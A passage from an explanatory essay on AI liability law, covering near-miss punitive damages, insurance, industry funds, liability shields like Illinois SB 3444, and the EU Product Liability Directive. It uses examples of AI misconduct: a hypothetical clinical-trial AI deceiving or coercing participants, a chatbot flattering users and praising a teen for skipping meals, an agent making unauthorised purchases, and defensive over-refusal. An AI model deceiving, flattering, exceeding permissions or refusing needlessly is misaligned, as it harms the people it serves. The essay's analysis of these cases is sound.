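A smaller company can have almost no assets to pay damages with. Lovo, which makes AI voices, had $245,224 in assets when it filed for bankruptcy. Actors were suing it for allegedly copying their voices, and a judge paused their case (Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026)). A long trial could cost more than all of Lovo's assets.

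### Paying for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants developers to pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. He points out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that nobody could sue after human extinction, and that a much smaller disaster could still bankrupt the developer. His proposal has three steps:

1. Courts or legislatures make developers strictly liable when they train or deploy AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties, because negligence law rarely treats building such a system as careless in itself.
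2. If such a system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court adds punitive damages based on the catastrophe that the developer risked. The claimant doesn't have to prove malice.
3. Developers must carry liability insurance, and the required amount rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when too few people volunteer, deceives or coerces others into taking part. Some of them become ill. The injuries are modest, but a system that behaves this way could do much more damage if it were more capable or had a more ambitious task.

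Suppose releasing the system carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 5 chance of a near miss like the clinical trial, with $20 million of injuries. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but the developer could pay only a small fraction of the damages if it happened. After a near miss, the court would therefore award $5 billion in punitive damages on top of the $20 million in compensation, because a 1 in 5 chance of paying $5 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe. A $300 million safeguard that halved both risks would save the developer only about $2 million in expected compensation. It would also save $500 million in expected punitive damages, so the developer would buy it.

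The calculation depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the jury put it at 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would be $50 billion, but at 1 in a million they would be $50 million. Experts on AI disagree about the probability by at least a factor of 1,000, and a jury has no record of past catastrophes to consult.

A developer might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe, for example by training the system not to deceive patients but doing nothing to stop it from deceiving other people. Weil would concentrate the punitive damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. That's the right principle, but to apply it the court would have to understand why the system behaved as it did, and even the developer may not know.

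The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and here they are 250 times as large. Potential harm can help justify a higher ratio. The Court had allowed 526 to 1 in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But most victims of a catastrophe would not be parties to the lawsuit, and *Philip Morris* forbids a jury to punish a company for injuring people who are not parties.

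A legislature could turn the $5 billion into a civil penalty so that the participants in one trial wouldn't get a windfall, though the constitutional limit on excessive fines would still apply. It would also need to decide whether insurance could cover the award. California and New York, among other states, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so Weil's second and third steps would conflict in those states.

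### Whether liability punishes knowledge

Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits discourage companies from studying their own models. This is a deeper objection to relying on tort law for the most advanced AI, because courts and officials learn about a new model's dangers largely from the company that built it.

Suppose a $5 million test would show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the test shows that it can, the developer must either spend $200 million on a fix or release the model with written proof in its files that it knew of the danger. If the developer skips the test, a claimant must first show that a reasonable developer would have run it. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law is inadequate for these risks and in some respects "actively perverse".

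Strict liability removes part of this problem. The developer owes the same compensation whether or not it knew of the danger, so testing can only help it avoid the accident. Weil's punitive damages bring some of the problem back, because a test that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 would make the award ten times as large as in the example. A court could respond by assuming a high risk unless the developer's own tests supported a lower one. This would give developers a reason to test, but also to design tests that their models would pass.

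Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because it takes more account of benefits that the developer doesn't capture. He suggests that when an AI system does something that would be a crime or serious wrong if a human did it, such as theft, the victim could go to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. This would make internal documents less important.

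Legislators could also limit the use of companies' safety research as evidence in lawsuits. Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to report safety problems to expert bodies without most of those reports becoming evidence in malpractice suits. A similar rule for AI tests would encourage companies to report problems candidly, but it would deprive claimants of the kind of evidence that K.G.M.'s lawyers used against Meta.

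The perverse effect should be strongest for dangers that only a developer can discover. It's weaker for a chatbot that flatters people, because millions of users can see the problem and outside researchers can measure it. Abolishing liability also wouldn't necessarily help while there is little regulation. In their 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues called tort law a useful stopgap and a second line of defence, since industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency, though they would choose regulation if they had to pick one.

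### How an insurer could make a developer careful

Insurance could in principle restore a judgment-proof company's incentive to prevent harm. If the $10 billion developer had to insure the full $100 billion, the premium would be at least $1 billion a year. The $200 million safeguard would reduce the premium by $500 million, so the developer would buy the safeguard.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the developer has even less reason to be careful because someone else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making the customer pay the first part of any loss, inspecting the customer's work, and refusing cover or payment to customers who ignore their conditions. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866 when boiler explosions often killed people, sent engineers to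 examine the boilers it insured.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares how careful companies are with and without insurance. In its model, insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. The possible gain is largest when companies would be far too careless without insurance, for example because they are judgment-proof, overconfident or expecting a government bailout. Cristian Trout has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though that company did not fund his research.

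Trout expects insurance to be most useful against catastrophic accidents that injure outsiders, because customers put less pressure on companies to prevent such accidents. He thinks AI developers have further reasons to neglect catastrophic risks. They are racing for market share, and each pays the full cost of safety research that also benefits its rivals. An insurer that covered all the developers could pay for the research, since it would save money whichever developer avoided an accident.

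Whether this happens depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. An insurer that demands six months of testing will lose business to one that asks the developer to fill in a form. Trout cites critics who found that insurers underprice risks to win customers and encourage those customers to tick boxes or hide information. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods describe how the lawyers who handle data breaches, often chosen by the insurer, discourage investigators from writing reports that could come out in court. The insurer then learns little about which precautions work, so Ramakrishnan's problem can affect insurers as well as courts.

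Trout proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to buy cover for catastrophes from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. They could not use a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the one company it covers, because that company would in effect still bear the risk. Trout thinks a broad mandate for small amounts of routine cover would be worse. He also finds that insurance works best when liability doesn't depend on fault or rests on a single party.

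A single insurer could be strict without losing customers to competitors, but it would also have no competitors' prices to compare with its own. If it were a mutual owned by developers, it might be slow to tell them to delay a profitable release. The best protection against that reluctance is that every member would pay for the others' accidents.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power already works partly this way. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of a large reactor to buy private insurance, which since 2024 has meant $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's roughly 95 reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. The two layers together provide about $16.3 billion. After a serious accident, operators give up the defence that they were careful, so their liability is strict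 in practice, but it is capped at that $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but hasn't guaranteed any.

The insurers paid about $71 million after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and no accident has reached the second layer. Because an accident at any plant could cost every operator money and weaken public trust in all of them, each has a reason to watch the others. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the industry responded to Three Mile Island by setting up its own institute to inspect plants and press weak operators to improve.

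The cap is harder to defend because it leaves victims to bear losses above $16.3 billion unless Congress pays. The operator that causes an accident also pays the same amount per reactor into the second layer as operators that did nothing wrong. That operator still has a strong reason to avoid an accident, since it would lose the reactor and have to clean up the site, whereas an AI developer whose model helps a criminal might lose no property.

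Removing the cap on liability wouldn't ensure that a company could pay. Japan doesn't limit a nuclear operator's liability, and compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has passed ¥10 trillion (more than $60 billion). The plant's owner, TEPCO, would have collapsed without government support.

Nuclear insurance also depends on close regulation. Federal inspectors work at every American plant, and a reactor stays where its operator built it. But users can copy an open-weight model onto thousands of computers, and its developer may not know who they are. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, so each would have to contribute much more to raise the same sum.

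### What insurers offer AI companies

Insurers have so far responded to AI largely by limiting what they cover. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. One of Berkley's exclusions would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI, so a bank could lose cover for a dispute because a chatbot had answered the customer's first question.

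Exclusions create a market for specialist insurance. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that major insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbots' false answers. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies through the Lloyd's market that pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did in earlier tests. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and has advertised cover of up to $50 million. These policies are much more suitable for a retailer whose chatbot promises the wrong discount than for a developer whose model could help start a pandemic.

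Large developers have struggled to buy enough cover even for ordinary lawsuits. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the true amount was much lower. $300 million would pay for only 50 awards the size of K.G.M.'s. Anthropic agreed that year to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, five times OpenAI's reported cover, and was using its own money. Both companies had discussed setting aside investors' funds for future claims. That would help victims get paid, but it wouldn't bring in an outsider to check the companies' work.

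Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They can cover house fires because most houses don't burn down in the same year, but if thousands of businesses use one AI model, a single flaw could injure customers at all of them on the same day. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not a mistake by one developer that caused thousands of losses at once.

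### Compulsory cover, industry funds and the state

Governments could combine several arrangements to pay for a loss this large. The table uses the same $10 billion developer and assumes that its accident causes the full $100 billion of harm. Each row adds to the one above.

| Arrangement | Developer pays | Insurers pay | Rivals pay | Taxpayers pay | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages alone | $10bn | $0 | $0 | $0 | $90bn |
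| Compulsory insurance of $5bn | $10bn | $5bn | $0 | $0 | $85bn |
| Four rivals contribute $10bn each | $10bn | $5bn | $40bn | $0 | $45bn |
| The government covers the rest | $10bn | $5bn | $40bn | $45bn | $0 |

Compulsory insurance would do little for these victims because $5 billion is small compared with the loss, though it is far more than OpenAI reportedly had. It would help victims of a company like Character.AI much more. A $50 million policy would have roughly matched what the company's assets fetched at auction, and in most cases the insurer would have to pay even if the company was bankrupt. But insurers would decide who could enter the market. A start-up that couldn't find cover would have to close, even if its product was safe but too unusual for insurers to price.

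An industry fund can raise much more. Friedman proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) that leading developers should pay the damages that a bankrupt rival can't. These developers understand one another's technology better than any insurer does, so they could press a reckless company to change. They could also use that power to keep out a competitor, and antitrust law might limit their cooperation. The money is less certain than the table suggests, because a catastrophe could frighten investors away from every AI company just when the contributions were due.

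A fund could instead collect a levy in advance, as the United States did with a tax on each barrel of oil to pay for spills. The money would be available even if the companies failed. But a flat levy on computing power, for example, would charge careful and careless developers the same rate, so it would compensate victims without giving developers a reason to take more care.

Only a government could pay the last $45 billion, and the promise to pay it can make the accident more likely. Trout calls this "charity hazard". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share their losses from future attacks. The programme now covers 80% of an insurer's losses above a threshold, within a total of $100 billion a year, and insurers pay nothing for it in advance. Insuring an office block doesn't make terrorists attack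 more often, but free government cover could well lead an AI developer to spend less on safety. A fee that rose with the danger of each model would reduce this problem, if officials could measure the danger.

Tran questions whether taxpayers should support private AI companies this way, since AI, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly provide a public good. This is a stronger argument against subsidising the companies than against compensating their victims. A government could pay the victims first and then recover as much as possible from the developer, whose shareholders would lose everything before taxpayers lost anything.

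Victims abroad might still get nothing. Tran gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may be able to sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unclear. A national fund could exclude those patients. Tran sees treaties on nuclear accidents, which deal with some claims across borders, as a possible model for AI. But Tran doubts that governments competing to build the technology will agree on a similar treaty.

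## What liability does to innovation, and proposals to limit it

Insurance and industry funds help victims get paid, but critics of liability worry that companies will have to pay so much that they stop making useful products.

### Benefits a company can't charge for

Suppose a company offers a free AI tool that helps people decide whether to see a doctor. Each year the tool provides $100 million of benefit to its users, earns the company $10 million from advertising after costs, and makes mistakes that do $15 million of harm. If the company were strictly liable for that harm, it would lose $5 million a year on the tool and withdraw it, and society would lose $95 million a year in net benefits. The company could start charging for the tool, but many of the people it helps would then stop using it.

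As with the chatbot companion, the company pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. This is an average across the economy, so it doesn't show that any particular chatbot does much good.

The argument is a reason to reject strict liability, but it does not justify immunity. Under negligence, a careful company would owe nothing for the $15 million of harm and would keep the tool running. Suppose a check costing $1 million would prevent $5 million of that harm. An immune company would have no financial reason to run it. The government could instead keep strict liability and pay the company a $6 million grant. The company would earn $1 million a year without the check and $5 million with it, so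 it would run the check. But officials would have to know which products deserve a grant, and voters may not want to subsidise AI companies.

### Errors and defensive design

Negligence law protects a careful company only if courts can recognise that it took care. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification of AI companies, points to the difficulty a juror would face in deciding whether a developer chose reasonable tests ten years earlier. By the time of the trial, the technology will have changed so much that the verdict may not help other developers decide what to do. This speed of change is a better reason to limit liability than complexity alone, which is a weak reason because juries already judge surgeons and aircraft designers with the help of experts.

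A company that can't predict what a jury will accept may buy precautions that protect only itself. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease. In states that directly limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial change in deaths or complications, which suggests that some of the earlier treatment had done little for them.

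Liability encourages chatbot developers to make their products refuse requests needlessly, much as it encourages doctors to practice defensive medicine. People rarely sue over a refusal, so liability discourages harmful answers much more than useless ones. Competition partly corrects this, since users can switch to a more helpful chatbot.

### Manufacturers, implants and small aircraft

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers facing different liability costs in the early 1980s. Low and moderate costs were associated with more innovation, and very high costs with less. At the sample average, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which suggests that companies were designing safer products. But other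 differences between the companies might explain part of the pattern.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) tests the effect of liability on innovation using lawsuits over medical implants. Vitek, a small maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants also alarmed other suppliers, and several large ones stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

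Patenting of implants then fell by 36% compared with other medical devices. The suppliers' patenting of such materials did not fall significantly, probably because implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most of these suits, unless they made or sold the implant or supplied materials that did not meet the agreed specifications.

The history of small aircraft is weaker evidence that liability harms an industry than manufacturers suggest. American manufacturers delivered about 17,800 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits over old planes, and in 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed making piston-engined planes, which it had stopped making in 1986. Deliveries tripled to about 2,800 by 2000, still less than a sixth of the 1978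 figure. Recession and a large stock of used planes had also contributed to the decline, and the economic boom of the late 1990s helped the recovery.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that a plane became less likely to have an accident once it passed the age limit. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. But people on the ground have no control over how safely a plane is flown, and the 1994 law lets people who were not aboard sue however old the plane is.

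### What carries over to software

A manufacturer has little control over a plane it sold 30 years ago, but a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can withdraw it quickly, as OpenAI did within days of releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Such a developer therefore has little need for a law that bars claims over products past a certain age. An open-weight model is more like an old plane, because its developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

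Because software costs almost nothing to copy, one safety improvement can protect every user at once, and its cost per user may be tiny. A flaw can spread just as quickly, so a software maker is more likely than a ladder maker to face very high liability costs.

The implant study is probably the best warning for AI. Many AI products use free software libraries or open-weight models whose makers earn little or nothing from each use. If a product's seller goes bankrupt, people harmed by the product may sue those makers, who could then stop supplying their work, as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. Congress could protect suppliers who don't control the final product, as it did for suppliers of implant materials. That law would not protect OpenAI or Meta when they offer a chatbot directly to the public.

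### Caps and obedience to regulations

The simplest limit on liability is a cap on damages. From 1975 to 2022, California allowed victims of medical malpractice no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering. A cap makes a company's costs easier to predict and insure, but it requires no safety measure in return. It is also hard on the families of teenagers, because teenagers usually earn little and most of the family's loss is not financial.

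Caps on liability can even discourage innovation, because doctors who face fewer lawsuits have less reason to buy safer equipment. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that after states limited healthcare providers' liability, patenting of medical devices fell, mainly among inventors in those states.

Another way to limit liability is to protect companies that obey regulations. At present, American carmakers can meet every federal safety standard and still lose a lawsuit. The House Transportation Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026), proposed in May, would change "does not exempt" to "exempts" in the relevant statute, which would stop claims that a carmaker should have done more than the standard required. The committee's milder *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (2026) would let compliance with certain standards rule out only punitive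 damages.

The value of trading immunity from lawsuits for regulation depends on the regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most state lawsuits over its design. The Court noted that regulators spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. Devices that received a quicker review, averaging 20 hours, did not get the same protection. American law requires no comparable approval for a chatbot, so a developer has nothing similar to offer in exchange for immunity.

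### Contracts instead of lawsuits

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional and advised the White House on AI in 2025, thinks open-ended tort liability could halt the software industry's growth. He observes that innovative technologies often have limited liability, citing COVID vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone masts. These examples don't show that the limits caused the innovation, and some of the limits are narrower than they look. American launch companies, for example, must insure against injuries to third parties.

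Ball doubts that developers can keep their present protection, and he isn't sure that they should. He suggests two compromises. A regulator could set standards and give developers complete or partial protection in return, or a standards body could publish best practices that protect any company that chooses to follow them. Under the second, a start-up with a better idea could ignore the best practices and accept the risk of a lawsuit. Ball worries about the politics of a central regulator, and he fears that protection based on best practices would gradually erode.

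Ball's more ambitious proposal is for AI systems to negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent. A florist might get generous cover for the agent's mistakes, while a hospital would bear more of the risk itself. Developers that took part would be protected from tort claims. Ball thinks businesses would prefer guaranteed payments to the "casino dynamics" of lawsuits. He doesn't think this would work for catastrophes, but he also doubts that liability does much to prevent them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs.

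In a comment on the Hyperdimensional essay, a reader objected that a bystander has no contract with the developer. If a careless developer injures her and owes her nothing, she bears the loss even though the developer could have prevented it far more easily than she could. The reader would reduce the cost of lawsuits instead of abolishing the claims. Ball's contracts could include payments to bystanders, but the bystanders would not be there to negotiate them, so his proposal is much better suited to deals between two businesses.

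### Immunity in exchange for openness or audits

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the case for giving companies immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. A company that doesn't have to fear lawsuits can be more open about its practices, so outsiders can help prevent harm. This would address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability punishes developers for studying their models. The table compares three proposals to limit liability with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would limit state regulation instead.

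| Proposal | What the developer must do | Who checks | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal) | Publish and update information about its model | Mainly courts, after an injury | Immunity for many errors when professionals use the model |
| SB 813 (California) | Earn a certificate | Private bodies approved by the state | A defence against claims for injury and property damage |
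| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Publish a safety protocol and a report, and follow the protocol | Courts, after a disaster | Immunity for the largest harms unless it was reckless or meant to cause them |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Follow a published safety plan and pass audits | Auditors and, for the largest developers, licensed verifiers | Freedom from new state rules on the same subjects |

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would give AI developers immunity from liability for tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who would remain liable to their own patients and clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish how it tested the model and how it intends the model to behave, and update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. A developer that acted recklessly would lose the immunity.

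Lummis's approach is reasonable when a lawyer can check each citation. It is harder to defend when a scanning tool finds tumours that no doctor can see, because the doctor can't tell when it has missed one. Her bill would also limit liability in exchange for disclosure, without requiring the tool to get any safer. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, in its 2025 form, was more demanding of developers in California. The attorney general would have approved private organisations to set standards and certify AI systems, and could have withdrawn approval if new technology made an organisation's methods obsolete, so the standards could have risen over time. But developers could have chosen their certifier, and an organisation that rejected too many customers' systems would have lost business to a more lenient one. The bill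 stalled in committee in 2025, and California's two-year legislative session ended in November 2026.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", and developers might have to do little to qualify. A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve either a weapon of mass destruction or an AI system doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

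The developer would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, but the bill sets no minimum level of safety. A company could write a weak protocol, follow it and keep its immunity. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for immunity by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. The EU option could become stricter as those requirements change, but developers would not have to choose it.

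The threshold also creates a strange incentive. At the US government's figure of more than $13 million per death, a careless but not reckless developer that helps cause 99 deaths could owe about $1.3 billion, but it could owe nothing if one more person died.

OpenAI initiated the bill, according to Cutinello. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company defended its approach as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants developers to pay for near misses, told Munis that the bill gave near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, another law professor, said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on a company's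 state of mind.

Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) quotes a policy director at the Secure AI Project as saying that 90% of people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. That result is unsurprising because the question, as he described it, did not mention any safety measures the public would get in return.

In May OpenAI told the state Senate that it did not support the bill's safe harbour. According to Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), the company said that it had been "silent" on the provision and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement. This explanation is hard to accept, since the bill begins by offering immunity and most of the rest sets the conditions for receiving it. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, the last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

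OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a stronger Illinois bill, SB 315, which became law on 6 July. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audits start in 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for the largest developers.

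*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. Such an audit can catch a company violating its standards, but it gives the company no reason to adopt stricter ones. Negligence law is more flexible, because a precaution that was unusual in 2026 may be the minimum a jury expects in 2030. A safe harbour loses that flexibility unless someone independent keeps raising the standard.

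### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough drove two of its three American makers out of the market. The third charged $11.40 a dose in 1986, of which about $8 was for liability. That year Congress created such a fund, financed by a tax that is now 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents.

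The US vaccine injury compensation fund publishes a list of injuries and presumes that the vaccine caused them if they began within a set time. Victims must apply to the fund before they can sue, and the law bars claims that the vaccine's design was defective. The fund has paid more than $5 billion since 1988. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Amy Finkelstein, 2004) examines three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the fund, and links them to about 2.5 times as many new clinical trials. It does not isolate the effect of limiting lawsuits, because the other two policies increased demand for vaccines.

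A fund can also protect companies while doing little for victims. People injured by COVID vaccines generally can't sue and must apply to a separate fund with a one-year deadline. By 2025 the fund had received more than 13,000 claims over COVID vaccines and treatments and had paid only a few dozen.

No-fault funds still need to establish what caused the injury. Doctors know when a child received a vaccine and which side effects to expect, but depression after months of talking to a chatbot has no such pattern. A fund would be easier to run for an AI agent's unauthorised purchases. Haykel gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. A fund could check the agent's log and refund him for much less than a lawsuit would cost. A vaccine-style tax would not reward the developer of a more careful agent, though, so regulators would have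 to do more to keep agents safe.

### Overriding the states

Developers could also gain protection through pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration considers "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. According to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026), the proposal would also restrict developers' liability for unlawful acts that other people commit with their systems.

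Such a restriction could defeat future claims like the Florida widow's, even if the developer had been careless, without requiring developers to take any particular safety measure in return. The case for a national standard is stronger for rules about how developers train and test models than for tort law, because a company can't easily build a different model for each state. Carmakers have coped with differences in state tort law for a century.

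In June the administration also offered to support federal laws on children's online safety, age checks and digital replicas if Congress would block state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

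The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, it would preserve "generally applicable laws", which should include ordinary tort law, though the summary doesn't name it. The largest developers would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate, so the standard could rise as practice improved. But the verifiers themselves would have broad immunity from lawsuits, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), and this would weaken their incentive to be careful.

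None of these efforts had produced a statute by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats take control of the House in January, and Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum that states can exceed. That would let Illinois keep any rules that protect people better than the federal ones, but companies would lose much of the uniformity they want from pre-emption.

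## How lawmakers are rewriting the rules for software and AI

Congress has not yet decided who should pay when an AI system injures someone, but the European Union has settled much of the question. Its Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and makes companies strictly liable for certain harms from defective software. The directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and each of the 27 member states has until 9 December 2026 to pass its own version.

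### A claim under the EU directive

Suppose an American company launches a companion chatbot in Hungary in February 2027. Anna, a 17-year-old in Budapest, talks to it every night. It praises her for skipping meals, and that autumn she goes into hospital with anorexia.

In an American court, the company could first argue that its chatbot is a service, as OpenAI has done in Florida. The directive removes most of that argument because it defines software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. But its preamble states that information is not a product, which leaves the company a narrower defence. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and one reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that the wrong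 advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The company could say that Anna is also complaining about bad advice. She could reply that, unlike a newspaper, the chatbot adapted its encouragement to her every night.

Anna can sue the chatbot's developer, because the directive treats it as the manufacturer. If the chatbot runs on another company's model and the model is defective, she can sue that company too, and either may have to pay her in full. She can also sue the importer or the American company's authorised representative in the EU, if there is one. A business that substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control becomes a manufacturer itself. People who give away open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds their code into a product is liable for its defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers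 an open-weight model that a large company gives away for strategic reasons.

Anna must then show that the chatbot was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectation test. She doesn't have to describe a safer design or prove that anyone was careless. The court must consider, among other things, how people would foreseeably use the product, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to behave unexpectedly remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

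If an update makes a chatbot encourage dieting, the company can't avoid liability by showing that the first version was safe. It is also liable if it failed to supply an update needed for safety. These duties last as long as the company controls the software, which for a chatbot on its own servers means as long as anyone uses it.

### Evidence and presumptions

The company has the test results and training records that would show why the chatbot behaved as it did. Anna can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible. American claimants already get such documents through pre-trial discovery, so this is a bigger change in Europe. Belgium's government accepts that the new duty goes beyond its existing rules, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey of national laws, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Companies reasonably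 worry about their trade secrets. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that Dutch law may not protect those secrets well enough. It also warns that the directive never defines "plausibility".

Anna still has the burden of proving defect, damage and cause, but the court must presume that the chatbot was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order.
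- The chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her illness if the illness is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

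How much this last rule helps depends on how much proof a country's courts normally require. Suppose the evidence suggests a 55% chance that the chatbot caused Anna's illness. An American jury could already find for her on causation, because it only has to decide that the chatbot more likely than not caused the illness. A German judge ordinarily has to be convinced that a claim is true, so the same evidence would fail in Germany without the presumption and could succeed with it. At 40% she would probably lose in both countries, although the directive doesn't define "likely" either. The presumption therefore brings the standard of proof for many European claimants closer to the American one, but it doesn't solve the problem that anorexia and depression have many causes.

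National drafts may widen the differences. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden describe the "excessive difficulties" in less demanding language. Jones Day reports that Sweden thinks the presumptions reverse the burden of proof in practice. The directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text, so courts may have to decide whether these versions are lawful.

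### Defences and losses

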